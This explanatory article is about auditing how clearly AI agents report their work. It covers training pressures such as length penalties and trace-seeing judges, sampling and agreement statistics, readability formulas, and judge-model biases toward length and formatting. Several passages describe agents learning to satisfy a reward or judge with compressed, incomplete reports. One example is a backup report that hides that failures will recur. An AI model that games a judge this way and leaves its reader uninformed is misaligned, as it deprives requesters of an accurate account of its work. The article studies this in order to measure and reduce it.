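Dense prose needs a different explanation, because RLHF tends to reward longer answers. Clark and colleagues think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a more plausible source. If only the right answer earns a reward and space is limited, a model may learn to write more densely. In their second experiment, they created this pressure with a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for every token the model writes.

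The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one English sentence. Given the event "eat", with "the cat" as the one who eats and "the fish" as the thing eaten, it could write "The cat ate the fish." The reward for a sentence *y* written in response to a prompt *x* was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*, *y*) × *f*(*y*) − *λ*|*y*|

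The value of *c* is 1 if the sentence contains every phrase from the event in its proper role, and 0 otherwise. The value of *f* is 1 if the reply is a single, properly punctuated sentence with nothing added. The number of tokens is |*y*|, and *λ* is the penalty per token, which Clark and colleagues set to 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1.

Suppose that a student read a book and a professor wrote it. Two correct sentences differ by one optional word:

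- The student read the book that the professor wrote.
- The student read the book the professor wrote.

If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sentences have ten and nine tokens. With *λ* = 0.03, the sentence with "that" scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the sentence without it scores 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The model writes 16 sentences for each event, and the training method compares each score with the group's average. If half of the sentences contain "that", the average is 0.715, so the shorter sentence is 0.015 above it and becomes more likely. The effect is tiny, but it always favors leaving out "that". "The student read the book" is even shorter, but it fails the content check and scores −0.18, so training doesn't reward leaving out the professor.

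In half of the runs, a second term held the model near its starting point. It subtracts *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. For a short sentence *s* and a long sentence *l* that are both correct and differ by Δ tokens, Clark and colleagues derive the balance between the two terms:

log [*π*\*(*s*)/*π*\*(*l*)] = log [*π*ref(*s*)/*π*ref(*l*)] + *λ*Δ/*β*

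Here *π*ref is a sentence's probability in the original model, and *π*\* is its probability in an ideally trained one. With *λ* = 0.03, Δ = 1 and *β* = 0.04, the last term is 0.75, which multiplies the odds of the short sentence by about 2.1. A model that originally used both forms equally often would end up using the short one 68% of the time, or 92% with *λ* = 0.1. If *β* is zero, there is no balance point, and the odds of the short sentence keep rising for as long as training continues.

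The real training runs followed this pattern. With *β* at 0.04, the preference for short forms rose gradually as *λ* increased. With *β* at zero, every penalty above zero made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in both "that" constructions used in training. People use both forms and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are harder to predict.

When both *λ* and *β* were zero, the final share of short forms ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. So training could push the model towards a single form even without a penalty, and the penalty ensured that it was the short one.

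Clark and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the trained models gave to short and long versions of constructions that this training had not covered. The preference for omitting "that" carried over to other places where the word is optional, as in "sure (that) the door was locked". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, and only without the *β* term: "the old house's roof" became more probable than "the roof of the old house". The original model already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", which left little room for change. But the preference for "to catch the train" over "in order to catch the train" didn't grow, nor did the preference for active over passive sentences, even though these short forms usually save two tokens. The models seem to have learned to drop "that", but not to be brief in general.

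The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely, but it doesn't show that this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6. Clark and colleagues couldn't see how developers train those models, and they say that finding the cause would ideally mean studying frontier models during post-training. Researchers have published methods for making models reason in fewer tokens, such as *ShorterBetter*, but that isn't evidence that a particular developer used them.

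The short sentences in the experiment are also ordinary English. The program that checked them required every phrase of the event word for word, so the model could not coin a label or leave out a fact. In a coding task, unit tests check only the code, so a penalty on each token could also remove words that a reader needs. Nobody has shown that this pressure turns a clear explanation into a label like "stale-lock gate". The Olmo model that reasons uses difficult wording more often than the basic one, which is consistent with the idea, but training a model to reason changes much more than the penalty on each token.

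### Explanations from people who use agents

The remaining explanations come mostly from people who work with coding agents, and none of them rests on an experiment.

Training with judge models may be one cause of unclear reports. When a judge scores an agent's work, it often receives the whole trace, including every file the agent opened and every label it invented. Such a judge can understand those labels in the final message, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving them unexplained. After many rounds of training, the agent may write as if every reader had seen the trace. This would explain undefined labels and missing background better than a length penalty does, because they can appear even in long, wordy reports. It doesn't explain every obscure label, though. One programmer had to ask an agent what it meant by a "3-submission backtest budget", even though the phrase came up in the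 programmer's own session. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a model, one with a judge that sees the trace and one with a judge that sees only the final message.

Agents also write a great deal for other agents. They give instructions to helpers, read the helpers' replies, and summarise their own earlier work when a session becomes too long for the model's input. If training contains many such messages and few for people, an agent may learn a style that suits other models. The dense wording appeared even in the coding sessions that Clark and colleagues recorded, where each model worked without helpers and with automatic summaries switched off. If writing for agents is the cause, most of the effect must therefore come from training.

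Long runs may make the style worse. *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that on 10 June 2026 Ethan Mollick described jobs in which several Claude agents reinforced one another's phrasing until it became increasingly specialised and hard for outsiders to understand. His example came from a nine-hour task. He thought the text made sense but compared the effort of reading it to that of reading Shakespeare, and he advised users to ask for plain English. Another user suggested that the model invents codenames while it reasons about a problem and then uses them in its messages.

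This is one experienced user's impression, not backed by a count of labels at the start and end of a run. Mollick wrote in *what it feels like to work with mythos* that the AI "still writes in the same weird style", which suggests that the style did not begin with these long jobs. Other users have seen compressed phrases after a single exchange. An auditor can check Mollick's account against a particular report by finding where each odd label first appears in the trace. The account fits a label that the agent coined in the second hour and used for the next seven, but not one that first appears in the final message.

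Another conjecture is that agents learn to describe changes because so much of their training consists of editing code. Programmers usually review a change as a list of removed and added lines, which works because they can see the old version. The habit causes trouble in prose when readers can't. For example, one program's description said that only its first step worked. An agent finished the others and changed the description to "All 8 steps run end-to-end", which would puzzle readers who hadn't seen the old description. A judge that had seen it would also have found the new one clear, so an auditor can't tell from this symptom which of the two causes is at work. People make the same mistake when they revise a document for a colleague who has read the first draft.

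Agents would still have some difficulty writing clearly even if their training weren't flawed, because they can't tell whether the requester has followed every message or has just come back after nine hours. A requester who has been away needs explanations that would bore one who has kept up. Developers also find it hard to train for clarity, because a program can check whether code works much more easily than whether a paragraph is clear.

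### How both pressures can act on one model

A developer can train the same model on chat using human preferences and on code using automatic tests, and the model may use habits from both in one report. A reward for length can add whole sentences while a penalty on tokens removes words within them, so one report can have both problems, as the report on the broken backup did.

A single reward can also make a report both very long and too dense to follow. Suppose a judge model adds 0.05 to the score for each finding in a report, and training deducts 0.002 per token. Any finding that takes fewer than 25 tokens then raises the score, however trivial it is. Explaining that the next crash will stop the backups again might take 30 tokens, which would lower the score by 0.01 overall. "Recurrence path still open" takes perhaps five tokens and raises the score by 0.04, as long as the judge has read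 the trace and can interpret the phrase. The report with the highest score therefore lists every finding, important or not, in the fewest words that the judge will accept.

A developer who noticed only the length might raise the penalty. At 0.004 per token, a finding has to fit into 12 tokens to be worth including. Trivial findings that fit would stay in the report, and the findings that take the most words to state would disappear first.

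## Setting up an audit: the reader, the sample and the pass mark

To measure how often an agent's reports fail their readers, an auditor needs to decide who the reader is, what that reader must be able to do afterwards, which reports to check and how many failures to accept before opening any of the reports. An auditor who decides after reading them can unintentionally settle on a reader for whom most of them pass.

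### Who the reader is

People who have watched an agent work find it hard to judge its report as a newcomer would, so the auditor should write down what the reader knows and doesn't know. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful distinction between what the requester has and hasn't seen. It assumes that the requester knows the common terms of the field and has seen their own messages, the files they supplied and the agent's earlier replies. The requester has not seen the agent's tool calls and their results, its own notes and documents, the summaries it made when a session grew too long, or the memory it loaded at the start of a new one.

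For the agent that repaired the broken backup, two reader profiles might look like this (constructed for illustration):

| | Engineer | Operations manager |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Database maintenance | Running the department that uses the database |
| Request | None; he looked on while the agent worked | "Find out why the nightly backup stopped" |
| Files held | Server logs, backup settings | Backup schedule |
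| Has not seen | The agent's private notes | The logs, the notes and everything since her request |
| Must decide | Whether the repair was right | Whether to pay for a permanent fix |

The engineer and the manager both read "Stale-lock gate tripped post-crash; cleared, nightly green, recurrence path still open." The engineer saw the agent find the lock file, so the report passes for him, and a longer one would waste his time. It fails for the manager because she can't tell from it that the next crash will stop the backups again, so she doesn't know she has a decision to make.

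If both will use the report, the auditor has to choose whose needs come first. The international standard *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1:2023) gives priority to the primary audience when readers' needs conflict. Its example is an income tax form, which is mainly for the taxpayer and secondarily for the tax agency. The manager has to act on the backup report, so the auditor should judge it by her profile.

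Often nobody knows how closely the requester followed the work, so the safest assumption is that they saw none of it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model the same about the reader of its final summary. If the requester has no time to take part in the audit, someone else from the same field can read the report instead. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly recommends checking instructions written for a model by showing them to a colleague who has minimal context on the task.

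### What the reader must be able to do

The ISO standard defines plain language as communication in which "wording, structure and design are so clear" that intended readers can easily "find what they need", "understand what they find" and "use that information". The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* summarises the standard's four governing principles as relevant, findable, understandable and usable. So a report can also fail because it leaves out what the reader needs.

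The manager should be able to find the warning about the next crash, understand that it means another stoppage, and use it to decide about the permanent fix. ISO also counts people who skim for specific information as readers. If she would spend two minutes on the report, the person judging it for her should spend no longer.

Using a report means different things in different jobs, so the auditor should describe a task that a reader can visibly succeed or fail at.

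| Task | What the reader should be able to do after one reading |
|---|---|
| Approve a change | Say what will change, what could go wrong and how to undo it |
| Choose an option | Name the options and the main reason to prefer one |
| Find an error | Point to the assumptions and untested claims most worth checking |

Smith's twenty-page plan would have failed the last of these, because nothing in it marked the refund format as an assumption.

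Asking readers whether a report made sense is a weaker test. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, surveyed 12 people about two explanations from a program that schedules hospital nurses. (The program follows written rules and fills in sentence templates, so it is not a language model.) One explained why a nurse had not got a day shift. Giving it to him would have put a colleague on the night shift against her wishes. Nine people answered that this made sense, and three that it made sense after rereading. Yet five of the 12 also answered that they needed more information to understand the program's behaviour, so at least two of them were among the nine who had said the explanation made sense without rereading.

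### Which reports to check

A simple random sample may consist mostly of reports on short, easy jobs. The auditor can avoid this by stratifying, which means sorting the reports into groups and drawing at random from each.

The best evidence for sorting by length of run comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had eight models write 60 replies each and used a reader model to judge whether the requester could understand and use them. Replies failed 40% of the time after one or two tool-calling turns (messages in which the agent uses at least one tool) and 70% after three or more. This gap appears within each of the eight models, though it is small for one, so it does not arise only because the two models with the most tool-calling turns also had the highest failure rates. Replies written without any tool call failed 48% of the time, so a short run does not guarantee a clear reply.

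After a long run, the requester may also have less information about the agent's work. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model writes fewer progress updates in longer chains of tool calls, and its final message may cover only the last step.

The auditor should count exchanges with the requester separately from tool calls, because an agent can make 200 tool calls in answer to a single message. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression, so the number of exchanges may also affect the wording. The case for separating jobs that used several agents rests mostly on Mollick's impression that agents reinforce one another's phrasing. Anthropic says that Fable 5 starts parallel helpers more readily than earlier models did, so these jobs will probably become more common.

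Revised documents need their own group because they may refer to an earlier version the reader never saw. A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* has had this problem with both Fable and GPT-5.5. Whoever judges a revised document should therefore see only the new version, unless the real reader has seen the old one.

Stratifying by all four features at once, with two categories for each, would make 16 groups, too many for most audits. A reasonable compromise is to stratify by length of run and by first or revised version, and only record the other two features. The auditor should also record which model wrote each report and for which project, since failure rates in Jiang and colleagues' study ranged from 30% to 82% across models and from 41% to 66% across projects.

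An auditor who deliberately takes extra reports from long runs has to correct for that when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose that 20% of an organisation's reports follow long runs, and that 70% of those fail, compared with 43% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 43%, or about 48%. If half of the sample came from long runs and the auditor just counted failures, the estimate would be about 57%.

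### How many reports to check

To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *E*, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²

reports, where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If about 30% of reports fail and the margin is 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or 323 reports. A margin of 10 points takes only 81. An auditor with no idea of the failure rate should assume 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385. If the agent wrote only 500 reports in the whole period, 197 are enough for the 5-point margin at 30%, because the sample then covers a large part of the total.

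The margin applies only to the sample as a whole. For a group of 20 reports with a 30% failure rate, the margin is about 20 points either way. An auditor who wants an equally precise figure for long runs alone needs 323 reports from long runs.

The formula also assumes that the reports are unrelated, but reports from one project tend to share labels and therefore faults. Jiang and colleagues' 480 replies came from 32 collaborations of 15 requests each, so they estimated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole collaborations at random and recalculating the failure rate. Their overall failure rate was 54%, with a 95% interval from 47.5% to 60%, or about 6 points either way. The simple formula would have given 4.5 points, so the 480 replies gave only about as much precision as 245 unrelated ones. An auditor with similarly clustered reports would need roughly 630 instead of 323, or could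 take one report from each project.

Merhout and Inclezan's survey had only 12 participants, too few to show that most readers would understand their explanations at once. For each of the two explanations, nine participants (75%) answered with a plain "yes", and Merhout and Inclezan conclude that their explanations make sense from the outset a majority of the time. But the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so the true share could be below half. This interval comes from exact binomial probabilities, because the formula above is unreliable for so few answers. If the true share were 43%, nine or more of 12 people would still say "yes" about one time in 40.

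More participants would narrow that interval, but they would still be judging two explanations. An auditor wants to know how often reports fail, and so should spend most of the reading time on more reports and less on having more people read the same report.

### Whether two people agree

Two or more people should label part of the sample separately, because a failure rate means little if another person with the same profile would have failed different reports. Jiang and colleagues' annotators read each reply once at normal speed, without knowing which model wrote it. They gave it one of three labels: readable, readable once someone added missing information, or beyond repair or not answering the question. Only the first label counted as a pass.

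The median reading time was 85 seconds for replies that most annotators failed and 50 seconds for the rest. At those speeds, one person would need about five and a half hours to read 323 reports with a 30% failure rate, plus time for the background. Most audits will therefore have only a subset labelled twice.

Suppose that two people label 100 reports (figures invented):

| | Ben: pass | Ben: fail | Total |
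|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ana: fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 85 reports, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. If each had handed out the same number of passes and fails at random, both would have passed 0.70 × 0.65 of the reports and both would have failed 0.30 × 0.35, which makes 56% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

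*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If Ana and Ben each fail five reports out of 100 and never the same one, they agree that 90 reports pass, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never agree on which reports fail.

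Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more people. It uses the same formula, but observed agreement is the share of pairs of people who agree on a report, averaged over all the reports, and chance agreement is calculated from everyone's labels combined. Suppose three people label five reports. All three pass two reports and all three fail one. The fourth gets two fails and one pass, and the fifth gets two passes and one fail. Every pair agrees on the first three reports, and one pair in three agrees on each of the other two, so observed agreement is 73%. Six of the 15 labels are fails, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.44.

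No value of kappa is right for every audit. Jiang and colleagues' five annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 after practice sessions, so near-perfect agreement is probably too much to expect. Kappa is also an estimate, and with Ana and Ben's 100 reports, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.50 to 0.82. If agreement is poor, the auditor should look at the disputed reports before blaming the labellers. Ana may have been picturing the engineer and Ben the manager. If so, the profile needs another sentence, and they should then label a new set of reports.

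### What a misunderstanding costs

ISO's definition says "easily" without saying how easily, so the auditor has to decide how much trouble is acceptable. One way is to add up the requester's time. All the figures in this comparison of three versions of the backup report are assumed:

| | Long | Dense | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,200 | 150 | 400 |
| Words read per minute | 200 | 100 | 200 |
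| Reading time | 6 min | 1.5 min | 2 min |
| Average number of clarifying questions | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Time on questions, at 4 min each | 4 min | 12 min | 2 min |
| Total | 10 min | 13.5 min | 4 min |

The dense version is the quickest to read but takes the manager the most time overall. The engineer reads it at full speed and has no questions, so it takes him or her 45 seconds, compared with two minutes for the plain version. The ranking depends mostly on the number of questions, so an auditor should replace the row for questions with real counts from past jobs as soon as possible.

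The table leaves out misunderstandings that nobody notices. Suppose the manager has a 5% chance of wrongly believing the backups are safe, and the resulting data loss would take 40 hours to fix. The expected time lost is two hours, far more than the reading and the questions take together.

The same kind of arithmetic can set the pass mark. Suppose a colleague could check and repair each report in six minutes before it goes out. Checking every report is worthwhile if the failure rate multiplied by the average time lost to a failed report exceeds six minutes. If a failed report wastes 24 minutes on average, the highest acceptable failure rate is 6/24, or 25%. If it wastes ten hours, the highest acceptable rate is 1%. This assumes the colleague catches every problem. If they catch only half, the acceptable rate doubles. An organisation may therefore need a stricter pass mark for reports that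 lead to deleting data than for lists of restaurants.

The auditor should compare the pass mark with the upper end of the confidence interval, not just with the estimate. Suppose the pass mark is 25% and 22% of 323 reports fail. The margin is about 4.5 points, so the true rate could be above 25% and the agent hasn't clearly passed. A 1% mark is much harder to meet. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to check 299 randomly chosen, unrelated reports and find no failures. A labeller who wrongly fails one good report in 50 would find a 2% failure rate even in a perfect batch, which is enough to miss the 1% mark, so every apparent failure needs a second reader.

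## Measuring length, readability and judged clarity

An auditor with 323 reports to check can measure all of them before asking anyone to act as a test reader. The measures in this section take little effort and help the auditor decide which reports to read first. They can't show that the requester would understand a report, because no requester takes part.

### Length, repetition and the position of the main finding

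Word count is the quickest measure, but it means little unless compared with the size of the decision. The operations manager can read about 400 words in her two minutes, so the 1,200-word version of the backup report is three times as long as it should be for her. A director choosing a new database supplier might reasonably read 2,000 words. The auditor should count only what the reader needs before deciding, so that an agent can put its evidence in an appendix without penalty.

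An auditor should count the words in a report even when the model was told how long to make it. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, asked five models to summarise biomedical abstracts and gave them the word count of a summary by a human researcher. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words. Gemma 3 averaged 29, but the other four models' averages ranged from 43 to 153. Qwen3 had the highest average, with a standard deviation of 1,799 words, so a few enormous summaries probably account for much of that average. An auditor should look at the median length and the longest reports as well as the average.

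A low word count isn't enough, since the dense 150-word version would also pass.

The next measure is the share of the text that adds nothing new. The auditor marks each sentence that only repeats the request, repeats an earlier sentence or announces what is coming. In the two-sentence report about the broken backup, one sentence adds nothing, and it contains 28 of the 39 words, or 72%. The share of words is a better measure than the share of sentences because it is closer to the share of reading time spent on text that adds nothing.

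What counts as new depends on the reader profile. An explanation of what a lock file is adds nothing for the engineer, but it may be the most useful sentence in the report for the manager. The measure also doesn't filter out trivia, since a list of every file the agent opened may be entirely new to the reader.

The auditor measures the position of the main finding by writing down what the reader most needs to learn and counting the words before it appears. In the two-sentence report, the warning about the next crash begins after 35 of the 39 words. In Smith's twenty-page plan, the invented refund format came after eleven pages. The number of words matters more than the percentage, because a finding 10% of the way into a 10,000-word report still takes five minutes to reach. But an early finding can still be unclear, and a report that opened with "Recurrence path still open" would get a perfect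 score on this measure.

### Readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school grade at which a reader could manage a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here are two reports on the same repair (constructed for illustration). The first uses short words:

> The gate tripped on a stale lock. I cleared it and the night run is green. The loop is still open.

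The second explains what happened:

> The backup program didn't start because a crash had left behind a file indicating that another backup was still running. I deleted the file, and the backup succeeded last night. The next crash will cause the same problem unless you approve a permanent repair.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 21 | 45 |
| Sentences | 3 | 3 |
| Syllables | 22 | 64 |
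| Words per sentence | 7 | 15 |
| Syllables per word | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| Grade | −0.5 | 7.0 |

According to the formula, a preschooler could read the first report and the second requires a seventh-grade reading level, but the manager could act only on the second report.

Ehara's interpretation of the formula, in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026), helps to explain the mistake. With sentence length held fixed, one grade corresponds to a rise of 0.18 in the average word's surprisal. Surprisal here depends only on how common a word is, not on the words before it. Since *e*^0.18 is about 1.2, each grade allows words about 1.2 times as rare. Ehara compared this with research on children's vocabulary, which gives a rise of 0.16 a year, and concluded that the word part of the formula is a scale of vocabulary growth. Young children know the words "gate", "lock" and "loop",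 so the formula counts them as easy even when the manager doesn't know what the agent means by them.

The grade is also easy to improve without helping the reader. Replacing the two commas in the second report with full stops gives five sentences averaging nine words and lowers the grade from 7.0 to 4.7.

Lyu and Ke applied seven readability formulas to their summaries. All five models' summaries scored as harder to read than the researchers' summaries on every formula. They also scored as harder than the original abstracts, with one small exception (Llama 4 on the Dale-Chall formula). The average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 15.3 for the researchers' summaries, 16.2 for the abstracts and between 18.1 and 23.8 for the models' summaries.

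Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely on jargon while researchers adapt to their readers. A rough check with the formula suggests that jargon is a better explanation for Qwen3's higher grade than for gpt-oss's. The model with the highest grade, gpt-oss, averaged 38 words per sentence against the researchers' 22, which accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 grades between them. For Qwen3, sentence length accounts for only about 1 grade out of nearly 8, so most of the gap must come from longer words. No readers took part in the study, so it can't show whether either model's summaries were harder to understand.

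### How well the formulas predict people's experience

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is a poor guide to what readers think of a text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The grade's correlation with the ratings was 0.16. With only 60 summaries, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.40, so the true correlation could be zero. Dale-Chall, which checks how familiar the words are, had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

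One summary in the study described a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a very serious lung disease". Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The technical term made its scores worse, and the formulas don't account for the explanation next to it. An agent's report that defines its terms may get a worse score for the same reason.

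Eye movements give a similar result. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from news articles, each in its original form or a simplified one. If a readability formula works, the paragraphs whose scores improve most with simplification should also show the largest gains in reading ease. Traditional formulas, commercial scoring systems and language models that estimated a school grade all predicted these gains poorly. Surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each word is given the words before it, tended to predict them best.

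Most of the formulas did better when Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared paragraphs on different subjects, which suggests that the formulas partly measure how hard the subject is. If an auditor compares the grades of a report on database locks and a report on train times, the difference may therefore reflect the subjects more than the writing.

Both studies measured how easy a text was to read, not how much people understood. Researchers originally fitted many of these formulas to scores on comprehension tests, so the formulas have some connection with understanding. But their usual purpose was to assess the difficulty of school texts, which don't normally use labels the author has just made up. For agent reports, the readability grade is most useful as a warning. If it rises sharply between two reports on similar jobs, the auditor can look for long sentences, then use a parser to find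 the particular constructions that cause trouble.

### Counting technical terms

A program can search reports for a list of terms that readers are unlikely to know. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system of agents that predicts whether an insurer will refuse to pay a hospital's claim. The reports are for billing staff, so the researchers counted statistical terms such as "log-odds", "propensity" and "lift". Of 100 reports, 77 contained at least one listed term, even though the agents were told to use plain language.

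The remaining term was almost always "lift", which here means how many times higher the refusal rate is for a particular combination of medical codes than for claims in general. A list catches known problem terms like this one well, but it would also flag a report about a hospital's lift, or one that had just defined the term. Somebody therefore needs to check the matches.

A fixed list can't include a term that an agent has yet to invent. Campos and colleagues' sample report contains "actionable lever" and "counterfactual recourse", neither of which is among their example terms. Both phrases concern changes that might get the claim paid. An auditor can catch coined terms only by comparing the report with what its reader has already seen. A list would also miss the report's statement that obtaining approval before treatment would change the chance of refusal from "94.3% → 79.8% → 94.3%".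 That sentence contains no technical terms, but a billing clerk would struggle to say whether to seek the approval.

### Scores from judge models

A judge model can consider things that no formula measures, such as whether a report explains its terms. Cachola and colleagues asked five language models to rate the 60 summaries, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.56. In their best prompt, they told the model to rate a text 1 if it needs expert knowledge and 5 if the general population could read it, and not to use Flesch-Kincaid or any other formula.

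This doesn't contradict the eye-tracking study, in which language models did badly. That study compared two versions of the same paragraph, so the knowledge the reader needed hardly changed. Judge models may be better at detecting that a text needs expert knowledge than at telling which of two wordings is quicker to read.

Benchmarks for research agents usually give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to score the writing quality of reports from 0 to 100, based on "coherence and organization, clarity and readability, conciseness, and stylistic consistency". The nine systems in the study all scored between 66.9 and 72.2, while their scores for whether the cited sources supported their claims ranged from 15.0 to 68.6. The narrow range of writing scores could mean that all nine write about equally well or that the judge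 can't tell good writing from bad.

Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Early*, evaluate reports that prepare salespeople for customer meetings. Their readability score is the plain average of five marks, each from 1 to 5:

- structure and flow of information
- fluency and style
- complexity of words and sentences
- cohesion and coherence
- presentation and formatting

All the systems averaged between 3.67 and 4.06 for readability. One of them, GPT-4.1 with a search tool, scored 3.92 for readability but only 1.44 for how well its reports answered the salespeople's questions, on a scale where 1 means no answer at all. The system that answered the questions best scored 3.70 for readability. So a report can score high for readability and still be nearly useless.

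Averaging can also hide a serious failure. A report full of undefined labels might get 1 for complexity and 5 for everything else. Its average would be 4.2, higher than that of any system in the study. An auditor should keep the marks separate and fail a report that does badly on any criterion the reader depends on.

Replacing general criteria with questions about one reader also helps. To answer "Is the report clear?", the judge has to imagine who is reading. "Does the first paragraph tell the manager that she has to decide about a permanent repair?" has a definite answer, and the judge can quote the sentence that supports it. The auditor can check the quotation in a few seconds.

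### Judges' preferences for length and formatting

The reward models of 2023 and early judge models preferred longer answers. Later results vary by judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a longer version of the other and the right verdict was a tie. The judges also compared plain-prose answers with the same answers in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. In this table, +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and −1 means it never did.

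| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length test had only 50 pairs, so each figure in that column could be off by about 0.25, and Claude's apparent bias against length may be chance. Most of the judges show a larger preference for markdown. Two people who looked at 30 of the markdown pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. A judge may therefore rate a report as clearer only because the agent added bullet points.

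Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for length in 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of length better. The near-zero correlations are also a little odd, because people often prefer the longer of two answers, and a judge that agreed with them should show some correlation.

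The newest judges seem to penalize padding rather than reward it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers padded the better of two answers and told the judges to ignore length. For all five judges, padding changed over 5 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding.

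In an audit of clarity, a judge may be correct to mark down a padded answer. But the same judge might also score an unexplained label such as "stale-lock gate" above an explanation of what happened, because the label is shorter. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test this, and they warn that their results may not apply to judging whether an explanation helps a lay reader.

An auditor can test a judge for length bias with pairs of reports that people have already compared. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. If the judge is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, its bias is 20 points towards length.

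One way to correct for a judge's length bias is to compare reports of similar length. If a judge prefers agent A's reports to agent B's 60% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the two reports are within 50 words of each other, A's advantage probably comes from length. A statistical version of this method, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often A would win if length made no difference. Both methods also remove the effect of real verbosity, so the auditor still has to report word counts separately.

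Soumik also tried asking the judge twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. The judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria. If its two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra ties, since people also called some pairs a tie.

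### Familiar style and the hidden trace

Earlier research found that judge models favour their own writing, but the evidence from newer models is less consistent. When Soumik's judges compared answers by Gemini and Claude, their preferences differed, but they didn't always prefer the model from their own family. Still, a judge from the same family as the agent may treat the agent's compressed phrases as natural. Using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution, though it won't help if both models write in the same style.

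Letting the judge see the trace is a more serious fault, since the trace can explain labels that the requester can't understand. The auditor should give the judge only the report, the original request and the reader profile. To measure the effect, the auditor can have the same judge score 50 reports with the trace and again without it. Reports that score much lower without the trace probably depend on something the requester never saw.

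Even when the trace is hidden, the judge can still use what it learned in training. It may recognize the term "stale lock" from thousands of pages about databases, while the manager has never learned it. The profile should therefore state the reader's field and instruct the judge to name any term that someone in that field might not know. A stricter method is to give a reader model the same limited information and have it use the report instead of scoring it.

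### Checking the judge against people

To check whether the judge can be trusted, the auditor runs it on the reports that two people have already labelled and calculates Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and theirs. Raw agreement is misleading here too. Norman and colleagues found that a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time on one widely used benchmark has a kappa of only about 0.48.

Even if a judge model does well on a public benchmark, the auditor still needs labels from people who fit the reader profile and haven't read the trace. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on one such benchmark and twentieth on another, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers. Neither benchmark consists of agents' reports to people who didn't see the work.

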